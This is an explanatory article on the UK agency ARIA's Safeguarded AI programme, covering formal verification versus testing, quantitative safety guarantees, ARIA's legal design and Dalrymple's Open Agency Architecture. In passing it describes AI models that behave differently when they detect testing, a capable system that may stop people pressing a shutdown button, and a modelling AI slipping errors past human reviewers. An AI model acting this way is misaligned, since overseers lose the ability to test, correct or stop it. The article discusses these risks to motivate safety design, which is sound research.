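# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: how a UK government agency came to fund mathematical proof as a route to AI safety

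## Proof, testing and what research funders can recognise

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds high-risk research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the budget at £59 million. The work began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, according to the programme's current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (a thesis is ARIA's term for the public document that states a programme's bet). The founder, the software engineer David "davidad" Dalrymple, wanted advanced AI to be used only with a checked mathematical proof that harm was improbable. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of that plan in November 2025. Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, published the current thesis in May 2026 and turned the programme towards tools for verifying software and other critical systems.

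ARIA knew its original aim was unfashionable. In its 2024 notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, it said that little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees "because they're considered impossible or impractical".

### Testing and proof

Engineers mostly gain confidence in software by testing it, which means running it on a sample of inputs and checking the outputs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its model allows. The difference between the two can be large even for a very small program.

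Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by checking the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. To find the middle, the usual program adds the lowest and highest remaining positions and halves the sum. Jon Bentley proved a version correct, and tested it, in the textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986). Joshua Bloch wrote another for Java's standard library. Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that both contained the same bug. The programs stored positions as 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. When two positions add up to more than that, the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program tries to read an entry at a position that does not exist. This can happen only in lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which nobody had in the 1980s. Bentley's error went unnoticed for two decades, while Bloch's was found after about nine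 years, when it broke someone's program.

Testing the faulty line on a handful of random pairs of positions would very probably have exposed the bug, because almost exactly half of the pairs it can receive trigger it. Testing every pair would take a computer some 73 years at a billion pairs a second, since there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ of them. The testers missed the bug because they drew their samples from the lists they had, and every failing pair belongs to a far longer list.

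One failing test shows that a program is wrong, but passing tests can't show that it is correct unless they cover every possible case. In a quiz about binary search in Communications of the ACM, readers could rule out each faulty version with one bad input, but they had to argue that the last version was correct. Erkok's *BrokenSearch* example on Hackage, a public library of code, uses an automatic prover for this. The prover treats the two positions as unknowns and looks for any values that break the rule. Given the old line for computing the midpoint, it returns a counterexample in which both positions are 2,147,483,647 and the "middle" is −1. Given a corrected line, it finds no overflow and proves that the result is the true midpoint.

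Bentley, however, had also proved his program correct. He had described the faulty line as setting a variable to the average of two others, which is true for mathematical integers but not always for integers in a computer. His proof covered every case in its model, but the model left out overflow. Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that it must also be tested. In 2008 he had to amend his own fix for the C language after a reader pointed out that it relied on behaviour the official standard did not guarantee.

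### What a guarantee consists of

The model for an AI system that helps run a power grid has to describe much more than arithmetic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the task among a world model, a specification and a verifier. A heating controller is a simple example of how they fit together.

In this literature, a world model is an explicit mathematical description of the environment a system acts in, which people can read and audit. (Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase for a neural network's internal representation of its surroundings.) Suppose that in the world model of a heated room, the gap between the actual and desired temperatures shrinks each minute to between 50% and 90% of its previous size while the controller is running. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not bring about. For the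 room, it could be that a gap that starts at 2 degrees or less never exceeds 2 degrees.

A proof certificate is a piece of evidence that the system meets its specification. For the heater, the square of the gap can serve as the certificate. It starts at 4 or less, and each minute it falls to at most 0.81 (0.9²) of its previous value. So it never exceeds 4, and the gap never exceeds 2 degrees. This proof holds for every permitted starting temperature and every sequence of good and bad minutes, even if the heater runs forever. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function, and Ammann's thesis treats it as the standard example of a certificate.

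The world model can be incomplete, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask that it cover the effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err towards allowing too many possibilities. If somebody leaves a window open in January and the model doesn't allow for it, the proof is still valid but the room will be cold. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on how people can know what AI systems are doing, lists a property, a model, assumptions and a match between the formal description and the deployed system among the things a proof depends on. It argues that these limits give formal evidence a definite meaning. That seems right, though the difficulty moves to the specifications and assumptions. As Ammann observes, trust concentrates there once machines do the proving, and people have to audit them carefully.

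In the settings that interest ARIA, nobody can promise that harm will never happen, so the specification is often an upper limit on the probability of harm. A proof that the system stays within that limit is a quantitative safety guarantee, which holds only if the world model is right.

People can trust a proof without trusting whatever found it, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Factoring works the same way. Splitting 8,051 into two smaller factors by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The search for a proof runs through an enormous number of possible steps, most of them dead ends, while the check only has to confirm that each step in the finished proof follows from a fixed set of rules. A proof checker, the program that accepts or rejects a certificate, can therefore be small enough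 for people to examine closely. An unreliable AI system can do the searching, because the checker will reject a bad proof.

Few projects used to attempt formal verification, because finding the proofs took years of expert effort and that effort rose steeply with the size of the system. That has begun to change. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These proofs concern ordinary software, where the world model is a description of a processor, which is easier to write than a model of a hospital or a power grid.

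### What counts as a result in AI safety

Most AI safety researchers do not try to prove things about AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the priorities of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and most of its technical agenda is experimental. Some researchers change how models learn, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. Others run evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do, or "red-team" models, deliberately attacking them to draw out harmful behaviour. Interpretability researchers look inside a neural network for the mechanisms that produce its outputs.

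Two findings that Casper and Mindermann cite are fair examples of what this field accepts as a result. Organisers of a large competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering text about biological hazards out of a model's training data made it more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as protections added after training did. Both results are numbers from experiments on existing models, so another laboratory can try to reproduce them, and a reviewer who has run similar experiments can judge how carefully they were done.

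The preference for measurable progress also appears in interpretability, where researchers once hoped to explain whole networks. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists "pragmatic interpretability", whose practitioners get feedback from proxy tasks and do not try to reverse-engineer networks completely.

All these methods test only a sample of a model's behaviour, so they can miss faults, as tests missed the binary-search bug. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. They also want evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, since it may then behave differently than in ordinary use. If it does, a larger sample of test behaviour is little help. When the programme launched, Dalrymple told TNW, in *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), that the big companies' approaches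 "rely on finite samples" and guarantee nothing about behaviour at deployment.

Formal methods are a small part of the field's research agenda. The previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), gave "guaranteed safety by design" a short section and conceded that usable world models "remain challenging to construct". Even specialists in programming languages expect resistance to formal methods. The abstract of *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote at PLDI, one of their main conferences, opens by admitting that people often dismiss such methods as too rigid, complex or unscalable for the most advanced AI.

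### Legibility as a selection pressure

Reviewers fund work they know how to judge. A machine learning reviewer can assess the design, budget and likely result of a proposed experiment on a current model, but would find a proposal for ten years of mathematics much harder to assess. Such experiments are legible to mainstream machine learning, meaning that the field's usual standards apply to them. Work that is not legible tends to lose funding and then researchers, including those who could have reviewed later proposals.

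John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), described the mechanism in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with two imaginary newcomers. Alice takes on a hard problem, how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. After a few months she understands why it is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob takes on an easier problem, gets some toy results, and continues to be funded. Alice has produced nothing, so funders who drop her for that reason have read the evidence correctly. But they can measure Bob's output far more easily than its value, so over many such cases the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth adds a psychological cause, that newcomers who glimpse the hard part of a problem flinch and then find reasons to work on something else.

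Wentworth's story is a model, and he offers no funding data to support it. He assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, but grants that under his model the easy problems could be the right ones to work on.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI safety, used the word "legible" in a slightly different sense in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai's legible problems are those that company leaders and policymakers can understand, and will therefore want solved before they deploy a system. Solving them brings deployment forward while the obscure problems remain, so Dai thinks such work may even do harm. Dai also remarks that problems obscure to leaders are probably obscure to researchers and funders as well, "and hence neglected". Several commenters doubted that leaders wait for problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon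 announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after a notorious failure of its chatbot, Grok. That objection weakens Dai's argument about deployment but doesn't affect the remark about funders. In ARIA's case, though, reviewers would have struggled to assess the proposed remedy rather than the problem, since anyone can understand why a failing power grid is bad.

A comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) quotes one such judgement, by Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, on a proposal for theoretical safety work. Gleave doubted that the ambitious versions were tractable, and felt that the more tractable work avoided the hard parts of the problem. By these standards, theoretical work can be faulted for being either too ambitious or not ambitious enough. The commenter complained that Gleave gave no reasons, but it is not obvious what evidence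 either of them could have produced at that stage.

The preference for experiments has defenders. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that nearly all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and that alignment will probably go the same way. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what it condemns is "correct prioritization by tractability". On this view, researchers should work where they can make progress, and a field that funded every deep but hopeless idea would waste much money and talent.

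Deep learning does have the empirical record that Aschenbrenner points to, but mostly in making AI systems more capable, where a failed technique soon shows up as a worse score. A rare and catastrophic failure may not show up in any score until it happens. Advocates of proof had no comparable record with large AI systems in open-ended settings, and a reviewer could reasonably have held that against them. But an approach without funding produces few results, so its lack of results is weak evidence that it would have failed. Studies of peer review offer some evidence on whether review panels favour approaches with a track record.

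At ARIA, a programme director conceives the programme, writes its thesis and decides whom to fund, rather than leaving the choice to a review panel. Safeguarded AI therefore raises the questions of why a state funder put £59 million behind an idea that most of the relevant field thought impossible or impractical, and what happens to unfashionable research when one person, rather than a panel, chooses it.

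## A new research agency and a plan that needed a funder, 2020 to 2023

### A British DARPA

ARIA began as an attempt to copy the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which was founded in 1958 as ARPA and funded forerunners of the internet and GPS. British ministers promised a similar funder in December 2019 and committed £800 million to it in the Budget of March 2020.

The money could have gone to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body that already spent about £8 billion a year on research. The UK government explained in a policy statement, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), why it wanted a separate agency. Researchers had complained that layers of approval and review can stifle creative work. Government projects also normally have to fix their objectives and forecast their economic impact well in advance, which is hard for research that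 may well fail. Bournemouth University's *UK Government policy week on the Blog* (2021) gave the first budget as £800 million over four years, with £50 million in 2021–22. That averages £200 million a year, a fortieth of what UKRI spent.

The new agency would differ from UKRI mainly in who made the decisions. The government expected it to hire "programme managers", whom ARIA now calls programme directors, for three to five years. Each would run a single programme and have the power to stop any project that disappointed.

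The policy statement gives the example of an imaginary industrial engineer who applies with an idea for a flying personal transport device. Within weeks ARIA pays her £50,000 to spend three months on a fuller proposal. If the proposal succeeds, ARIA employs her and gives her £20 million over five years. Each of her funding decisions then needs only two approvals, from the director of her technical office and the chief executive.

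In this example, the agency does most of its scrutiny at the start, when it judges a person and an idea. The UK government left ARIA's leaders to decide whether peer review would play any part later. In Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2021), a witness told the MPs examining the bill that managers at such agencies have "a lot more discretion" over projects than traditional science funders allow. An applicant with an unfashionable idea would therefore have to persuade a few people at ARIA rather than a panel from the field that had rejected it.

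### What the law protects

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* became law on 24 February 2022. Section 3, which came into force on 25 January 2023, allows but does not require ARIA to "give particular weight" to the potential benefits of research with a high risk of failure. The business ministry, BEIS, expected ARIA to use this permission. In the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), it predicted that ARIA would fully achieve only a small fraction of its goals, but would get some value from the rest through partial solutions and unexpected discoveries.

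The Act also bars ministers from dissolving ARIA for ten years, at least twice the length of a director's term. To dissolve it after that, they would have to consult the agency and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. This protection is limited because ARIA depends on grants that the Act allows ministers to make but does not require. Ministers can also give ARIA orders on national security grounds.

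Its exemption from freedom-of-information law was more controversial. The government argued that a small body should not bear the burden of processing requests. In *New research agency exempt from scrutiny* (2021), the transparency charity mySociety reported campaigners' objection that DARPA, the model for ARIA, is subject to the equivalent American law. BEIS then refused a request for the evidence behind the exemption. The Information Commissioner's Office overruled the ministry in April 2022, finding in *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy* (2022) that the public interest favoured disclosure.

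The *ARIA Framework Agreement* of February 2023, between ARIA and its new sponsor, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out the detailed rules. ARIA, not ministers, chooses the programmes. For its first multi-year budget, ARIA needed Treasury clearance for only one business case, which covered the whole agency. Public bodies must normally ask permission before spending money on anything "novel" or "contentious", but the agreement exempts ARIA's research from that rule.

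In return, ARIA must publish the recipients of its programme funding (except where national security is at stake), its larger operating costs and the regional spread of its money. The agreement does not require it to publish its reasons for choosing those recipients, and outsiders cannot use freedom-of-information law to make ARIA explain a programme director's choices. They can ask DSIT, which may release any relevant information it holds.

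ARIA sets three tests for a programme. It must aim at a scientific or technical capability that would change people's view of what is possible or valuable. The capability must have the potential to bring massive social and economic returns, and it must be one that nobody is likely to achieve without ARIA.

Under ARIA's last test, a lack of other funders counts in a proposal's favour, though a review panel might well take it as a warning. The test cannot distinguish a neglected good idea from one that others rejected for good reasons, so much depends on the judgement of the director and of whoever approves the programme.

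### HACMS: DARPA pays for proofs

DARPA had already shown that a state agency could get useful results from formal verification. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to build vehicles that hackers could not take over (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). Kathleen Fisher, who much later became ARIA's chief executive, led the programme.

DARPA began by hiring professional hackers as a red team to attack the unmodified vehicles. The team had six weeks, the source code and all the documentation, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The attackers connected to one of them, a small commercial quadcopter, in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

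The researchers then had three 18-month phases to do better. In the first, they rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, using languages and tools that rule out whole classes of error. They proved that the new software was memory-safe, meaning that it never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Many attacks depend on tricking a program into doing so. They also proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The proof doesn't cover messages that never arrive, so an enemy could still jam the radio. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in.

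The second phase was harder, because real vehicles contain a lot of software that nobody has verified. The researchers installed seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, and it comes with a proof that it can keep programs in separate compartments. The researchers put the critical software in one compartment and an ordinary Linux system running a camera application in the other.

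This time DARPA gave the red team full control of the Linux compartment from the start. The attackers destroyed the camera application during one flight, but they could not escape the compartment or disturb the flight. Boeing's engineers set up an uncrewed helicopter, large enough to carry two people, in a similar way. A safety pilot on board noticed no difference in how it handled.

Outsiders could easily appreciate these results. A general who cannot read a proof can understand that hackers spent six weeks trying to take over a helicopter and failed, although such a test proves much less than the mathematics does. Fisher and colleagues also describe a developer at Amazon Web Services who wanted colleagues to adopt a formal method. The developer avoided the term "formal method" and advertised a tutorial on "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", and the name helped the method spread.

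HACMS is only a partial precedent for what ARIA went on to fund. DARPA took limited scientific risk on the basic method, because seL4 and CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions, had already been verified. Fisher and colleagues call these two programs crucial to the decision to fund HACMS. The proofs also took a lot of work. The seL4 team needed about two person-years to design and write some 10,000 lines of code and another eleven to prove them correct, with a proof 48 times as long as the program.

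More importantly, the HACMS proofs were about software. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked, and they did not need a mathematical description of the weather or of the people below. Even in this narrow setting, the assumptions could fail. When other researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs, they found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. As with Bentley's binary search, the CompCert bugs were outside what had been proved. They were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. The researchers found none in the verified core after about six years of computer time.

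### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple wanted to extend mathematical proof from software to the world in which an AI system acts. According to ARIA, Dalrymple had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, worked at Twitter and spent five years on the idea of mathematical guarantees for AI. Dalrymple's earlier research project at MIT had tried to emulate a worm's nervous system.

In December 2022, while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dalrymple published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. The forum's *Open Agency Architecture* page gives the date as 20 December. The term "open agency" came from Eric Drexler, who argued in *The Open Agency Model* that people should give important tasks to a coordinated set of separate AI systems under human guidance rather than to a single opaque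 agent.

Dalrymple wanted an AI system that could "ethically end the acute risk period", the time during which somebody might build an AI that causes a global catastrophe, without itself creating a worse danger. Dalrymple called the post an early draft and in March 2024 added a note saying it was largely outdated. But the later programme took its main idea from the post, which was to keep the description of the world, the planning and the acting separate, so that people can inspect the description and a computer can check the plan.

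The work starts with building the world model. AI systems that Dalrymple calls modellers would turn scientific knowledge into mathematical descriptions, and people would review each piece, much as programmers review one another's code. The model would work at several scales. It could ignore individual molecules for a robot in an ordinary room, but it would have to include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion if the robot were doing a chemistry experiment.

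Nobody knows the exact probabilities that such a model needs. Dalrymple therefore proposed to use sets of probabilities, a technique from a theory called infra-Bayesianism. A power grid makes a simple example. Suppose scientists can say only that the chance of a storm tomorrow is somewhere between 1% and 5%. Under a certain plan for running the grid, a storm would cause a blackout with probability 10%, and without a storm the probability is 0.1%. If *p* is the chance of a storm, the chance of a blackout is

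0.10*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*).

The chance of a blackout is 0.2% if *p* is 1%, and just under 0.6% if *p* is 5%. If the specification allows at most 0.5%, the plan fails, even though it would pass at the midpoint of the range, where the chance is 0.4%. A plan that cut the risk during a storm from 10% to 8% would pass, because its worst case is 0.495%. In general, a plan passes only if the probability of harm stays within the limit for every distribution in the set. The set must include something close to the right distribution, but the modellers do not have to pick out which one it is.

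The set also has to be small enough for some useful plan to pass. If the scientists allowed for any chance of a storm up to 100%, the improved plan would also fail, and perhaps every other plan would too. One commenter on Dalrymple's post thought that most of the difficulty lay in this balance, and that if the method worked, there should be a toy example of it working. Dalrymple reportedly agreed and had such a demonstration on a to-do list.

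People would next write the specification, stating their requirements in the model's mathematical language with help from other AI systems called elicitors. Some elicitors would search for outcomes that meet every stated requirement but that people would still hate, so that people could add what was missing.

Dalrymple hoped to specify a limited set of requirements, mostly prohibitions, rather than everything that humans value. The "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is that such a set is enough to make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. For instance, you can protect someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels without knowing anything about music. Many of the prohibitions would protect boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. That would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

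Then an AI system would learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error inside the model. A model checker, a program that works through a system's possible behaviours, would try to prove that the policy met the specification. Other AI systems could suggest where the checker should look first, and bad suggestions would only slow it down. If several policies passed, a bargaining procedure would choose one that balanced the interests of different groups, and their representatives would vote on whether to use it.

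In the last step, the approved policy would act in the real world and assign small tasks to narrower AI systems. Every system would have a time limit, perhaps a week for the main policy and a minute for a narrow one, and its training would penalise it for continuing past that limit. Dalrymple called this a shutdown timer, as distinct from a shutdown button, which is harder to design because a capable system may have reasons to stop people from pressing it.

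Dalrymple thought it plausible that all these steps would work, and argued that if one did not, people would find out before deployment, making the project "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That argument is convincing for the proofs, because nobody would deploy the system if the checker found none. It is less convincing for the world model, where an omission, like the open window in the heating example, leaves the proof valid. Dalrymple proposed that some modellers look for events that the model allows but people find surprising. That would expose some errors, but not a danger that the model treats as impossible.

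### "This plan is crazy"

The original post was short and very hard to follow. Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a much longer explanation, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, on LessWrong on 19 April 2023. Dalrymple proofread it and wrote much of its appendix.

Kolly and Segerie judged the plan "crazy" but worth trying because the problem was "crazy hard". They reported Dalrymple's view that the world model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. They worried that the plan needed AI systems close to human level to write the model, so serious work could begin only when little time was left. They also worried that leading companies would have to stop building larger models for a year or more, and that somebody would have to decide which countries, religions and generations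 took part in the bargaining and how much weight each received.

Readers raised more technical problems in the comments on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. One asked whether the world model would have to list every flaw in a computer in advance, in case an AI system exploited an unknown one. Another replied that it would not, because the checker could reject any action that could not be shown to be safe using the model. That answer is reasonable, but if the model is crude, the checker will reject nearly everything, including most of the actions that make the AI system useful.

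A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry objected to the claim that the model "only" had to cover quantum chemistry and larger scales. Simulating how atomic nuclei behave in a cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processors. This objection is serious for an AI system that designs new materials or tiny machines, but it matters much less for a power grid, which engineers already model without simulating molecules. Another reader guessed that the project would take 60 years instead of six.

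The plan also attracted support. One reader, who had talked with Dalrymple for more than 20 hours, gave the idea a 10–20% chance of becoming a credible alternative to large language models and promised time and resources. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was sceptical of the technical hopes, but gave Dalrymple credit for having something rare, "a plan that is maybe feasible if they do work out".

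Few people were qualified to settle these disagreements. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, estimated that only three people in the world fully understood it. Kolly and Segerie suggested an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" as a first demonstration. A student who had spent six months learning the theory from Kosoy later wrote that the two of them could not guess what this meant. It would have been hard to assemble a competent review panel for such a proposal, and the panel might well have rejected it.

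The appendix contained a roadmap. Student projects would test parts of the idea in the third quarter of 2023, and AI companies would start their own projects by the end of the year. In late 2024 or 2025 the companies would formally agree to invest more, persuaded in part by a manifesto with "legendary names" on it. The roadmap included an international consortium by 2029 but no government research agency.

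### Proofs that hardware can check

In September 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They called proof "the only path" to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They reasoned that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

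They started from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to build this check into hardware. A chip would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and a drone or a DNA synthesiser would carry out only instructions that came with one. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI would write the programs and the proofs.

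The hardware was meant to deal with misuse. A terrorist could download a powerful AI system and remove its safeguards, but would still need a chip that would run it, a laboratory machine that would make the virus and drones that would spread it. Tegmark and Omohundro thought a safety proof should be compulsory at each of these points. They compared this to requiring companies to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it, except that machines would enforce the rule.

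Tegmark and Omohundro also differed from Dalrymple over neural networks. In Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, the final policy is a neural network with a certificate attached. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, because the insides of such networks are too messy to verify. They expected AI to discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code.

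The proposal is most persuasive on computer security. One can state fairly precisely that nobody should get into a computer without valid credentials, and HACMS had already proved something similar for a quadcopter. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected AI to become good at writing proofs, and Anthropic's work on software libraries in 2026 confirmed this. But Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a DNA synthesiser to require proof that a design is safe for humans, which would require a mathematical model of what harms a human body.

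### A funder for the plan

By 2023 governments had already spent a good deal on formal verification of software. DARPA had paid for HACMS. The verified programs that made HACMS possible came from publicly funded institutes: seL4 from NICTA in Australia and CompCert from INRIA in France.

AI safety was still a small field. Tegmark and Omohundro cited an estimate of less than $150 million in spending for 2023, and much of the work went into adjusting neural networks to fit human preferences. ARIA had a reason to describe earlier research on quantitative guarantees as scarce, because its rule was to fund work that would not happen without it. But the state of Dalrymple's plan in the spring of 2023 supports that description. The plan depended on proposed student projects, offers of help from readers and a call for open-source volunteers, *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency*,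 which covered mainly the modelling stage.

ARIA took Dalrymple on as a programme director in 2023, so the plan no longer needed to progress through small demonstrations before getting substantial funding. One of the two people who wrote the long explanation later reviewed it on LessWrong, remarking that Dalrymple had gone straight to the third stage of the roadmap and would now have to do the first two from inside ARIA. The reviewer was impressed by the coalition Dalrymple had built, but regretted that nobody had yet produced the promised toy example.

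A director at ARIA first defines a broad area of research, called an "opportunity space", and then develops a specific programme from it. Dalrymple's opportunity space was "Mathematics for Safe AI". ARIA says the Safeguarded AI thesis came from it, and published the first version of that thesis in February 2024.

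## The 2024 design: an AI system deployed only with a checked proof

In the first version of the Safeguarded AI thesis, Dalrymple turned the Open Agency Architecture into a plan that a research agency could fund. The plan still separated the description of the world from the AI system that acts in it. But it began with single applications, such as balancing a power grid, and treated defending humanity against rogue AI as an eventual use of the same methods.

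### A rule for deployment

The plan depends on a rule for deciding when an AI system is safe enough to use, which ARIA compared with the rules used in evaluations and red-teaming. In an evaluation, the developer chooses a finite set of questions, samples the model's answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. The developer releases the model if the estimated rate is at most *p*%. In red-teaming, the developer releases the model if highly skilled users cannot get it to give any unsafe answers.

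ARIA wanted a stricter rule:

For every *C* in *I*: E[the trajectory from *C* is unsafe] ≤ *p*%

Here *C* is one set of starting conditions in the place where the AI system will work, and *I* is an infinite family of plausible ones. The trajectory is everything that happens once the system starts running. E is the expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. So the operator may deploy the system only if the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most *p*% for every set of starting conditions in *I*.

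ARIA's rule requires the risk to stay within the limit for every starting condition, so a system can fail even if its average risk is low. Suppose a grid controller is certain to cause a blackout if it starts on a freezing morning with a particular power station offline, and that one morning in 1,000 is like this. An evaluator who samples mornings at random will put the risk at about 0.1%, and the controller will pass a limit of 1%. Under ARIA's rule it fails, because the risk on that kind of morning is 100%.

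The rule also concerns what happens in the world, while evaluators and red teams judge a model's answers. The same answer can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Users can build a released model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, and ARIA pointed out that there are far more ways to do this than questions anyone could ask in advance.

ARIA's rule permits a developer to do much less than an evaluation would. A developer can release a model that passes an evaluation to the general public for almost any purpose, but a certificate for balancing a power grid covers only the grid described in the world model.

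### The gatekeeper

Nobody can apply the rule by sampling, because the family of starting conditions is infinite. Applying it requires a proof, and ARIA called the workflow that would produce one the "gatekeeper". The workflow starts with a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models available. Developers make several copies and adapt them to different jobs.

Some of the copies help people write the world model and the specification. One discusses risks and benefits with the people the system will affect, and turns their conclusions into proposed changes to the specification. Others talk to scientists, read papers or analyse data, and propose changes to the world model. Much of this is clerical work, such as extracting figures from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, and correcting errors in them. People review every change in a version-control system before accepting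 it.

Another copy searches for a proof that a particular controller meets the specification in the world model. If it submits an invalid proof, the checking software returns a counterexample or an informative error message, and the search continues.

The last copy becomes the controller. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a neural network learns a task by trial and error. ARIA wanted a variant that would also make the network easier to verify, for example by removing connections or by training a simpler network to imitate it. When the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, developers could add that situation to the training data.

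Finally, a formally verified proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate. The AI system cannot be deployed without the checker's approval, but ARIA also wanted groups of stakeholders to use the proven figures to decide whether the benefits of each deployment justify the risks.

ARIA proposed to limit the modelling copies to roughly human ability, while the copies that search for proofs and control the system could be "potentially strongly superhuman". This division makes sense because people have to review what the modelling copies write, and a much cleverer copy might slip in an error that no reviewer would notice. The proof searcher can't do this, because all its work goes through the checker. The design therefore needs careful human reviewers and a correct checker, but its most powerful AI systems don't have to be trustworthy.

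### A limit on harm

The specification has to define an unsafe trajectory. ARIA gave an example, which in slightly simplified notation is

E[ ∃*v*: Harmed(*v*, AIController, *ω*) ∧ ¬Harmed(*v*, DoNothing, *ω*) ] < 10⁻⁴

The symbol *ω* stands for one complete draw of everything the world model leaves to chance, such as the weather and equipment faults. The formula means that there is less than a one in 10,000 chance that, with the AI controller in charge, at least one person comes to harm who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

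Both halves of the formula use the same *ω*, so they compare two versions of the same day. Suppose a patient at home loses power to a ventilator. This does not count against the controller if a storm brought down the power line and the patient would have lost power anyway, but it does count if the line survived the storm and the controller cut off the patient's street to save power elsewhere.

Under the formula, harming one person counts the same as harming a million, because it measures only the probability that anyone is harmed. A controller that never does anything passes because its probability of causing harm is exactly zero, so the specification must also require some success at the task, as ARIA recognised. A limit of 10⁻⁴ also means little until somebody fixes the length of the trajectory. If the limit applies to each day separately, the risk over a year can reach about 3.6%.

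Doing nothing is also a questionable baseline. If an AI system replaces the people who balance a national grid, "doing nothing" might mean that nobody balances it. Almost everybody would then suffer a blackout in that baseline, so the controller could do a great deal of damage before the formula counted any against it. The baseline would have to be something like the present operators' performance.

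*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines harm in a way that allows for this. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative would have led to a better outcome. The default depends on the context, and people have to choose it. The paper presents this definition only as a starting point, and calls using it in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

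### Uncertainty without probabilities

ARIA wanted a language for the world model that could express more than probabilities. An engineer can estimate the chance of a storm from weather records, but there are no comparable records for predicting what a hacker will do next year or how drivers will behave around a new kind of vehicle. Here a model can list the possibilities without assigning probabilities to them, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever possibility occurs.

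There are usually several ways to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, and they can give different probabilities. Suppose engineers know only that a new component's average lifetime is between one and ten years. If they treat every lifetime in that range as equally likely, the chance that the average is under two years is one in nine, or 11%. They could also describe the component by its failure rate, which is between 0.1 and 1 failures a year. If they treat every rate in that range as equally likely, the chance that the average lifetime is under two years is 56%. Neither figure is a safe basis for a proof, because the engineers have the same information in both cases and the difference comes only from how they described it.

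*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends modelling people nondeterministically, by listing everything a person might do. A model that accurately predicted human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence, and probably an unreadable one. The nondeterministic model is much simpler, but it makes the controller more cautious.

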